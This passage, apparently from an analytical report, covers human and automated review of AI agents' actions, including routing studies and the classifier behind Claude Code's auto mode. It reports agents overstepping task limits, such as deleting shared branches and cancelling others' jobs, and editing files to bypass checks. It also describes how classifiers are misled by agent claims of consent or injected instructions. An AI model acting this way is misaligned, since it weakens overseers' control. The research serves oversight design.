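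One in 40 is still rare, so most of the benefit would probably come from less repetition and fatigue. A hospital described in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* made a much larger cut, redesigning its software to produce 75% fewer alerts. The software had been producing 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them insignificant. After the redesign, staff accepted more of the alerts. If the hospital kept every significant alert, the share that were significant rose from 8% to about a third.

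Yan's experiment shows that a shorter queue doesn't by itself make people better judges. In a third group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent people the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. These participants blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed all 18. However, the whole session took about 11 minutes, so neither group had much time to tire.

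Repeated requests should be removed first, since Ancker and colleagues' results identify them as a particular problem. If an agent asks five times to email the same customer about the same delay, the software can combine the requests into one. Requests for reversible actions that reviewers always approve can be removed next. Someone should look closely at a sample of these first, because constant approval may mean either that the actions are harmless or that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

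When a reviewer has used up the budget, further requests should wait, go to someone else or be refused, but never go through unread. Managers will then notice the shortage of review capacity as handoff latency, whereas an overloaded reviewer can hide it by clicking faster. It makes sense to keep part of the budget for urgent requests late in the day.

*Rotation and varied work* are the usual remedies for wandering attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts, and moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. In the shop, reviewers could spend part of each day handling refunds themselves, which would also keep up the skill they need to judge the agent's refunds. These remedies come from other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them on people who review agents. Changing reviewers mid-case loses what the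 first one knew about it, so rotation should happen between cases.

Reviewers who have to wait before making the most serious decisions also need a task that is hard to do without reading the request, such as typing in the amount and the recipient, or opening the backup before approving a deletion. Otherwise they can wait out the delay without reading anything. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate their tendency to miss targets more often when the targets were rare. Neither did showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at.

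A second approver may help less than expected. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch 25%, but in practice each may rely on the other. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments in which working in pairs did not help searchers find more rare targets, while Becker and colleagues report mixed results from other studies. Two approvals are more useful when each person checks something different, such as the customer's claim and the payment details.

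### Better conditions or fewer reviewers?

A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that a bare prompt in the middle of another task is a bad way to ask people for a review, so it doesn't prove that people shouldn't be reviewers. Evans and colleagues' radiologists caught 70% of targets that appeared in only about 1% of cases. They had years of training, and looking was their job. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no such training, but better information more than halved their unsafe approvals. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that organisations should treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, instead of giving up on reviewers.

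The radiologists' result cost more than most companies would pay to review routine commands. The radiologists also flagged 20% of the healthy cases, and an agent would get little done if reviewers refused a fifth of its harmless actions. Nobody has yet shown that Hossain and colleagues' better prompts still work after three months when only one request in 1,000 is harmful.

Improving the conditions for review is most worthwhile when a mistake would be severe or the reviewer has information that the software lacks, such as that a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone. Anthropic made its classifier the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When there are hundreds of routine commands a day, reviewers are unlikely to keep reading carefully, however the approval prompt is changed.

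Sending people fewer requests also improves the conditions for review, provided the company doesn't cut the reviewers' time in proportion. If the shop reduces 200 requests a day to 20 and keeps the same reviewer for the same hours, each request can get ten times as much attention. If it gives that person 180 other things to approve, each request gets no more attention than before. A fair test of the two positions would repeat Anthropic's experiment with complete review requests and reviewers who had no other task, and would count the harmless commands that people and the classifier each stopped.

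## Training a router to decide which cases need a person

Fixed rules shorten the queue, but they treat every refund under £500 alike, including the few that are wrong. A trained router uses past cases to estimate the risk of each new one, so that reviewers spend their time on the requests where a second look is most likely to help. Much of the research comes from fraud detection and medical imaging. Most of the experiments use simulated reviewers, so the results are weaker evidence about real staff.

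### Confidence thresholds

The simplest router uses one number, the model's confidence that its own decision is right. It accepts decisions at or above a threshold and escalates the rest to a person. Suppose a model decides 1,000 refund requests, with 99% confidence on 600, 90% on 300 and 60% on 100. If its accuracy matches its confidence, it makes 6 errors in the first group, 30 in the second and 40 in the third.

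| Confidence needed to skip review | Decided automatically | Errors among those | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 36 (4%) | 100 |
| 95% | 600 | 6 (1%) | 400 |

The first 100 cases reviewed contain 40 errors, while the next 300 contain only 30. Each further cut in the error rate requires more reviewing than the last, so the team has to decide where to stop.

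A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A team can check this by grouping past cases by confidence and counting the errors in each group. If answers given with 99% confidence are right only 90% of the time, the team can use the measured error rates to choose the confidence threshold below which cases go to a person. That doesn't help if wrong answers have the same confidence as right ones, because no threshold can then separate them.

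*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this separation affects the amount of review needed. Sixteen AI agents each audited 750 cases from patient records, answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated its confidence. The researchers chose a threshold for each agent on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, an agent and its reviewers together had to exceed 76% accuracy by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

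Combined accuracy is the share of cases the agent keeps times its accuracy on them, plus the share it escalates times the reviewers' accuracy. The table compares two agents that would get the same score on a normal benchmark.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases it kept | 78% | 84% |
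| Combined accuracy, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The first row comes from the half used to choose the threshold and the rest from the other half. The accuracy on kept cases is calculated from the published figures. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence was a worse guide to its errors. Given one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, Sonnet 5 is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Guessing would give 50%, so even Sonnet 5 is a fairly weak router.

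The assumption that reviewers are 90% accurate is generous, given how people did in the experiments on approval prompts. The size of the gap between the two agents also depends on which thresholds were available. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same unaided accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but people had to review 62% of its cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M3. Its review rate was higher because the nearest threshold it could use was much stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

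A threshold that works on past cases can also fail on new ones. GLM-5.2 escalated 10.9% of cases, with an estimated combined accuracy of 76.2%, but it failed to meet the target because the data were compatible with an accuracy as low as 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of these policies passed on the second half, compared with 46% without the margin.

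The agents had finished their work before anyone decided whether to review it, so one set of saved runs was enough to test every threshold. When review happens in the middle of a task, the reviewer's answer changes what the agent does next, so testing each policy requires new runs or a simulation.

A router can also use signals other than stated confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A router that looked for such contradictions might catch errors that the agent stated with high confidence. The study included only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often similar contradictions in successful runs would cause false alarms.

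### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the reviewer's accuracy, and the reviewer may find the same cases hard. Suppose a review costs 5% as much as a wrong decision, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than five percentage points. On one request, the model has a 60% chance of being right and the reviewer 62%. On another, the model has a 90% chance and the reviewer 99%, because the reviewer can phone the customer. A threshold would escalate the first request before the second, even though review adds two points on the first and nine on the second.

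Learning to defer compares the two decision-makers directly. Let d be 1 if the router sends a case to the person and 0 if the model decides, and let a be the cost of asking, as a share of the cost of one error. The loss on one case is

(1 − d) × [model wrong] + d × ([person wrong] + a)

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Training aims to make the average loss over all cases as small as possible. For a given case, leaving the decision to the model has an expected loss of 1 minus its chance of being right. Asking has an expected loss of 1 minus the person's chance, plus a. So the best rule is to ask when

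P(person right) − P(model right) > a

When a = 0.05, the rule leaves the first request to the model and sends the second to the person. The penalty for asking should include the harm done by the delay as well as staff time. If misses do more harm than false alarms, as they usually do with agents, the rule must weight each error by its harm.

Calibration matters more here than with a simple threshold, because the routing rule subtracts one probability from another. A model that overestimates its probability of being correct by ten percentage points would keep many cases that a person should review.

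### How to train the router

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method trains two neural networks together, a model that decides cases and a router that chooses between the model and a person. The model gets little penalty for errors on cases that the router hands to the person, so it can specialise in the rest. In the 2017 experiments, this system was more accurate at every escalation rate than one that escalated by its own uncertainty. The best versions also beat both the model and the decision-maker working alone. However, the decision-makers in these experiments were software, trained with some information that the model lacked.

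The loss above is awkward to minimise because it jumps between 0 and 1, and neural networks learn by following gradual slopes. Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smooth substitute in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They use one network with an output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". The outputs are positive and add up to 1. In its basic form, with no cost of asking, the loss is

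−log(output for the true answer) − [person right] × log(output for "defer")

The first term rewards the network for the correct answer, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the reviewer got right. Suppose that 70% of requests of a certain kind are harmless and 30% are harmful, and that the reviewer is right 80% of the time. The loss is then smallest when the outputs for "harmless", "harmful" and "defer" are in the ratio 70:30:80, or about 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to the reviewer. This is the correct choice because the reviewer is right 80% of the time, while always answering "harmless" would be right 70% of the time.

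The same reasoning works for any probabilities, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising the substitute loss produces the best rule, a property called *consistency*. The loss must be modified if asking a person carries a penalty. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines this penalty as a multiple of the person's error plus a constant.

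Another option is to train two models separately. One estimates whether the software's decision is right, the other estimates whether the person's would be, and a simple rule compares the estimates. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue that this suits real organisations better than joint training. A jointly trained model never learns to handle the cases it expects to hand over, so it does badly on them when reviewers are off sick. It also can't give reviewers useful advice on those cases.

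Training the model and the router together could in principle reach higher accuracy, because training can focus the model on the cases it will handle itself. But an organisation that already has a working agent or classifier would have to retrain it, whereas separate training only requires adding a model of its reviewers.

### When reviewers can't take every case

The deferral rule considers each case separately, so it may escalate 300 cases to someone who can judge only 100. When review capacity is limited, the router should rank cases by the expected benefit of review and escalate from the top until that capacity is used up. The expected benefit is p × c × H − r, the same formula that set the refund threshold earlier, where p is the chance of an error, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, H is the loss from an error, and r is the cost of a review.

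Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases in three groups. Reviewers catch 60% of errors, each review costs £5, and they can take 100 cases.

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss for the group | Saved per review | Benefit after the £5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 0.5% | £100 | £400 | £0.30 | −£4.70 |
| Medium risk | 150 | 5% | £500 | £3,750 | £15 | £10 |
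| High risk | 50 | 20% | £2,000 | £20,000 | £240 | £235 |

The router should send all 50 high-risk cases to reviewers and fill the other 50 places from the medium-risk group. The next table compares this with other choices.

| Cases reviewed | Expected loss from errors | Including review costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | £24,150 | £24,150 |
| 100 at random | about £22,700 | about £23,200 |
| 50 high-risk and 50 medium-risk | £11,400 | £11,900 |
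| All 200 high-risk and medium-risk, with twice the capacity | £9,900 | £10,900 |
| All 1,000, with ten times the capacity | £9,660 | £14,660 |

Reviewing the right 100 cases cuts the loss from errors by more than half, while reviewing a random 100 cuts it by 6%. Doubling review capacity would save only another £1,000 after costs. Reviewing every case would be worse than reviewing the right 100, even if reviewers didn't get tired.

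This calculation assumes that the router recognises the high-risk cases. If it mistook half of them for low-risk ones and gave their review slots to medium-risk cases, the expected loss would be £17,025 instead of £11,400. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never block a correct action. If they refused one in ten correct medium-risk actions, and each refusal cost the company more than about £105, reviewing that group would lose money.

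Ranking cases only by how likely a mistake is would be simpler. *DKFraudNet*, a fraud-detection system, scores every user, and staff check the highest scores until their budget runs out. It also measures the smallest share of users that staff must check to find a given share of the fraud, which is useful for comparing routers. But ranking by likelihood alone puts a 30% chance of a £20 mistake above a 5% chance of a £5,000 one, although the first has an expected loss of £6 and the second £250.

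In practice, requests arrive throughout the day, and an agent can't wait until evening to find out whether its request made the top 100. The router can instead escalate only requests that meet a minimum expected saving, about £15 in the example, and raise that minimum as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) takes a similar approach. In its model, the penalty for asking a person depends on how busy the reviewers are, and the router learns as it goes from feedback that arrives late and only for the cases it escalated.

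### Matching cases to particular reviewers

Sending each case to the reviewer who is best at it can overload one person. Suppose a senior reviewer catches 90% of bad refunds and 80% of bad access requests, while a junior one catches 85% and 40%. The senior reviewer is better at both, but if each can take only one type, and the two types are equally common and harmful, the senior should take the access requests. Together they catch 82.5% of the bad cases, compared with 65% if they swap.

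DeCCaF, the system built by Alves and colleagues, makes this kind of assignment for a whole team. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraud, and a second estimates the chance that a given analyst would judge it correctly. A constraint-programming solver, which searches for the best arrangement within fixed limits, then divides each batch of cases among the analysts and the fraud model without exceeding anyone's capacity.

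Many earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every training case, which no company collects in normal work. DeCCaF needs only one opinion per case because its second model learns from the whole team's decisions, with the analyst's identity as an input.

Alves and colleagues tested the system on alerts from a synthetic set of a million bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts reviewed the alerts under six combinations of error costs and alert rates. The system learned from about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Calculated from their published averages, the cost was about 9% lower than with an earlier learning-to-defer method and 13% lower than with random assignment.

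In one of the six settings, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. When false alarms carried the smallest penalty, its estimates of which decisions an analyst would get right were worse than guessing. The setup assigned about a tenth of the alerts to the model and a tenth to each analyst, so people still handled about 90% of them. The 8.4% improvement therefore comes from distributing the same work better, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much review a company could drop.

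*FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023) provides the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts on the same kind of applications, so that others can test such systems. Some analysts rely heavily on the model's score, some consider few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. The dataset also includes 300 test scenarios, which limit each analyst's workload and sometimes make some analysts absent. In one scenario, where people could take up to a fifth of the cases and nobody was absent, three routing methods cut the loss from 918 with the model alone to between 753 and 780.

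A formula sets each simulated analyst's chance of error based on the details of the application. This is more realistic than random errors, but a system that learns the formula may do much worse with real people, whose mistakes needn't follow one.

Good matching can be unfair to reviewers. A router that sends the hardest cases to the best analyst lowers that analyst's measured accuracy and makes a colleague with easy cases look better than they are. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases and comparing reviewers only on those. The random cases also provide cleaner data for retraining the router.

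Customers can lose out as well. Models trained on the bank-account data tend to raise more false fraud alerts for applicants aged 50 or over. A router that could identify analysts with the same bias could send those applicants to other analysts. But a router that minimises only the total cost may not do so if the errors cost the bank little. *Predict Responsibly* therefore offers an optional penalty in the loss for differences in error rates between groups.

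### Reviewers who change

Most routers are designed as if a reviewer were as accurate at 5 p.m. as at 9 a.m. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a router that also accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already judged. Its simulated reviewers become more accurate as they warm up, reach a peak and then decline, a more elaborate version of the tiring reviewer in Turan's model. Because each escalation tires the reviewer and makes later judgements less reliable, FALCON learns by trial and error which cases are worth escalating, within upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work.

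The researchers scored routers by their average accuracy across every split of the work between person and model. On a set of everyday photographs, FALCON scored 71.7 and the best alternative 67.5 when reviewers tired quickly, in a pattern the routers hadn't trained on. When reviewers hardly tired, the scores were 79.7 and 77.3, and dividing the work was no more accurate than giving it all to one of the two.

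Another test used a fatigue pattern from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions were still simulated. In their model, hard and easy cases are equally tiring, and reviewers don't recover until the next session. A team that relied on this pattern would be guessing how quickly its own reviewers tire.

The router in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right, rather than assuming a particular curve, and escalates less when accuracy drops. It did better than an ordinary learning-to-defer system on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. The reviewers were again simulated, although in the image task their accuracy rose and fell as real annotators' accuracy had. The researchers found nine annotators who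 passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

This approach requires prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, which is hard to get for approvals. A wrongly approved refund may go unnoticed for weeks, and a wrongly refused one may never be noticed. Planting known harmful requests among the real ones would give the router some immediate feedback.

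### How routing changes what reviewers see

A router also affects its reviewers' accuracy through the mix of cases it sends them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that routers tend to escalate the type of case that was rare in their training data. In a set of chest X-rays where the rare type made up about 3% of the training images, three routers each escalated about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. This can be what a team wants if the rare cases are the harmful ones, but it means that rare cases make up a larger share of the reviewers' queue than of all cases.

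The researchers then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images, all escalated by a router, as smooth or not. People whose queue was mostly one type made more errors on that type than people with a balanced queue, whether those were the smooth galaxies or the others. Pesenti and colleagues suggest this is probably because people expect a reasonable mix of answers and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one.

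That is the reverse of what happened to the radiologists, who missed the rare cancers. The galaxy study used ordinary volunteers whose mistakes had no serious consequences, and the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it doesn't overturn the earlier research. But it suggests that a reviewer who assumes the router sends mostly dangerous requests may begin refusing harmless ones. Telling reviewers roughly what share of escalated requests turn out to be harmful takes almost no effort and might help.

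Pesenti and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with real participants. In one, people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases a router had chosen than on randomly selected ones. In the other, showing people the model's prediction pulled their answers towards it. So if reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, the software should also hide the router's verdict until they have recorded it.

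These tasks are short and use volunteers, so they can't show what happens when a company's staff work with a trained router for months, learn how it tends to route cases and start to rely on it.

### Too few labels and unfamiliar cases

A team that reviews every case has the best data for training a router, because it has a human decision on each one, and it should collect that data before switching the router on. Leitão and colleagues point out that the data gets worse afterwards, because nobody reviews the cases the software decides and the escalated ones are unusually hard. A router trained only on the cases it escalated therefore learns little about the others.

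The labels also have to record whether the action was actually harmful. If the team uses reviewers' approvals as labels, and the reviewers have been rubber-stamping, the router will learn that almost everything is safe.

Harmful requests are rare, so it takes a long time to measure how often one reviewer catches one type of them. Measuring a 60% catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 harmful cases. If one request in 100 is harmful, that means 9,200 reviews, or 115 working days for someone who judges 80 a day. Most teams would do better to estimate catch rates for broad groups, as in the worked example, and check the estimates with planted requests. Matching individual reviewers to individual cases makes sense only where the volume is very large, as in bank fraud.

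A router can also assign high confidence to wrong decisions on cases unlike any in its training data. One trained on card refunds has no basis for assessing a refund through a payment service the shop added last week, but it may still report 98% confidence. Ordinary software can guard against this by escalating any request that involves a new tool, a new kind of recipient or an amount outside the range in the training data.

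People create some unfamiliar cases on purpose. Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their methods in response to detection systems. An attacker who learns what the router treats as safe can make a harmful request look safe. The router should therefore rely where possible on facts that neither the agent nor a customer can edit, such as the account's age or the amount already refunded. It should also be unable to let through an action that the fixed policy marks "approve first" or "never allow".

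Changes on the organisation's side can also invalidate a router. Chatrath and colleagues separate changes that need only a new calculation from those that need new test runs. The shop can recalculate the threshold from saved results if it raises its accuracy target or its reviewers become more expensive. If it switches to a new model, gives the agent another tool or starts serving a different kind of customer, it has to run the agent on new cases and test the router again.

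## How coding agents approve their own routine actions

A router can also return a doubtful case to the agent and let it try something else. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do this when a second AI model decides whether to approve actions in the user's place. A person has to step in only if the agent gets stuck. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the company's version in March 2026 as a "middle path" between frequent approval prompts and no checks.

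### One command through auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug and "clean up old branches", a request that Anthropic adapted from its log of real incidents. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. The session would go roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads and searches the code. The tools for this are on an allowlist because they can't change anything, so the classifier never checks them.
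2. The agent edits the login code. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the developer can review them later in the version history.
3. The agent tries to run `git push origin --delete old-login old-search`, which deletes two branches from the copy that the whole team shares. This command goes to the classifier. The first stage gives a one-word answer, yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs at once.
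4. The first stage flags this command, so the second stage takes the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The developer never said which branches were old and may have meant only the ones on their own computer. The second stage blocks the command.
5. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. It could list the branches and ask which ones to delete.
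6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets ordinary approval prompts again. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer's rules come first. A deny rule always blocks an action, and an ask rule prompts the developer even in auto mode. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that lets any Python command run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. If the classifier gives no usable answer, the software blocks the action.

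Handing control back to a person works only if someone is there. At launch, an unattended scripted run ended when it reached the limit. Now the run continues without the blocked action, so the agent can keep looking for another approach.

Anthropic also keeps changing the classifier's rules. At launch, the classifier blocked pushing code straight to a project's main branch. It now allows pushes to any branch of the current project, unless the branch's name suggests that pushing there publishes the code. Error rates from March therefore apply to earlier rules.

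### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the text of a command. The software removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could mislead the classifier by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since these may include web pages or files with planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

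In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. When the classifier was given only the actions, it missed the fewest overreaching ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

One drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may search a shared computer cluster and pick the job with the most similar name. The classifier receives a command to cancel job abc123 and has no record of who owns that job. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving nine models the same actions to check. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when they were given the results of earlier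 actions.

The classifier also can't see what a command will trigger. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command could erase the source code. The classifier can check a script the agent wrote during the session, because writing it was an action, but it doesn't receive the contents of scripts that already existed.

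Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy without network access, shows a model what changed, and keeps or discards the result. Harm fell to 6.9%, and blocks on harmless versions of the same tasks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

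The researchers built the winning system themselves, and they ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the test is better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells. A trial run can't undo a message sent outside the copy, so they cut off the network. Still, the difference is large, and as with human reviewers, it comes from giving the approver better evidence. Anthropic has added one such piece of evidence by showing the classifier whether a project has unsaved work before a command that might discard it.

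### Launch results and base rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on real actions | Misses among overreaching actions | Misses among data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

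The second stage checks only what the first one flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage let through.

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 are all actions that an employee refused or a later check flagged, so the classifier may do worse on the kind that nobody notices.

What these percentages mean in practice depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous.

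| Check | Needless blocks | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| First stage alone | about 850 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | about 40 | 1.7 |

With both stages, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which 8 are dangerous. Five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though it blocks only one harmless action in 250. That is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a needless block, whereas a needless escalation would take up a person's time.

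The second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action does at least about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. In most coding a miss does less harm than that, but with a production database it could easily do more, and using only the stricter first stage might then be better.

The ten dangerous actions are an assumption, but even at that small rate, a company whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would let through about 600 dangerous ones in a year.

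The number of blocks is weak evidence that the classifier is working well. At Gusto, the payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block.

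### When a vague instruction counts as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

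The current documentation sets a strict standard for consent. "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block, because it doesn't name the branch, and an approval normally covers one action. A restriction such as "don't push" also applies, but only while the message remains in the conversation. The restriction can be lost when the software condenses a long session, so anything that must never happen needs a deny rule.

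Independent tests have concentrated on vague requests and found far more errors than Anthropic did. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks with deliberately unclear limits, such as cleaning up files or restarting services. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. One reason is that edits to project files, which skip the classifier, made up 37% of actions that changed something. When the usual command wasn't available, agents edited the underlying files instead. Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of those that overstepped and blocked 32% of those that didn't.

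Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on another coding agent, Qwen Code. The automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 that were out of scope. When the researchers resubmitted those 24, Claude Code's checker approved 10 one time and 16 another, compared with 13 originally.

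The researchers also found where the errors came from. They counted an action as out of scope if the benchmark's answer key excluded its target. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that excluded the target wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without mentioning that it should delete only that user's files. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

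| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

So most of the misses reflect missing instructions more than poor judgement. A stronger model can't infer a rule that nobody stated, and switching to one didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. A human reviewer with only the transcript would probably have approved many of the same actions, but the user would have known whose files they meant, so unclear limits are one of the best reasons to ask a person.

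Stating the limits at the start worked even better than checking for them later. When the agents received the extra sentence with the task, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Sentences written by real users won't work quite as well, because the researchers took theirs from the answer key.

Other tests confirm how much an agent's behaviour depends on the wording of the prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Code never overreached when the prompt spelled out what the user had permitted, but overreached in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switched off confirmations and varied how clearly each request named the action and its target. Five combinations of agent and model crossed a boundary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

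Auto mode makes this problem worse by nudging Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. A team can compensate by writing the limits in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that both the agent and the classifier receive.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much auto mode allows beyond what a task needs. For everyday tasks such as updating a rent payment, they had the agent propose unnecessary actions, such as paying a stranger. Auto mode allowed 30% of these, weighted by potential harm, while four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%. Its looser limits seem to go with less friction, since it refused only 1% to 3% of actions within a task's scope, while the other systems refused 5% to 40%.

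The method was somewhat artificial, because Sharma and colleagues used the agent's background instructions to make it propose each action. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action.

### The evidence since auto mode became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The current documentation lists auto mode as the default on every plan when a developer works with the agent directly. Scripted runs still start with manual approval, and so do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

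Anthropic justified the change partly with its experiment, in which 1,053 testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. It also published two comparisons from real use.

The first covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode ones.

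These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto-mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Users also chose their own mode and may well have kept manual approval for riskier work, which could explain the higher rate of harm in manual sessions.

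In the second comparison, auto-mode users at companies that had adopted it shipped about 25% more pull requests. But auto mode was optional at the time, and people who turn on a feature for long unattended runs may already be the most productive users of agents. Neither comparison assigned people to a mode at random and then counted harmful actions and useful work in all their sessions, as a controlled trial would.

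Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the projects it protects, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, and the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't estimate misses in ordinary use.

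### Auto-review in Codex

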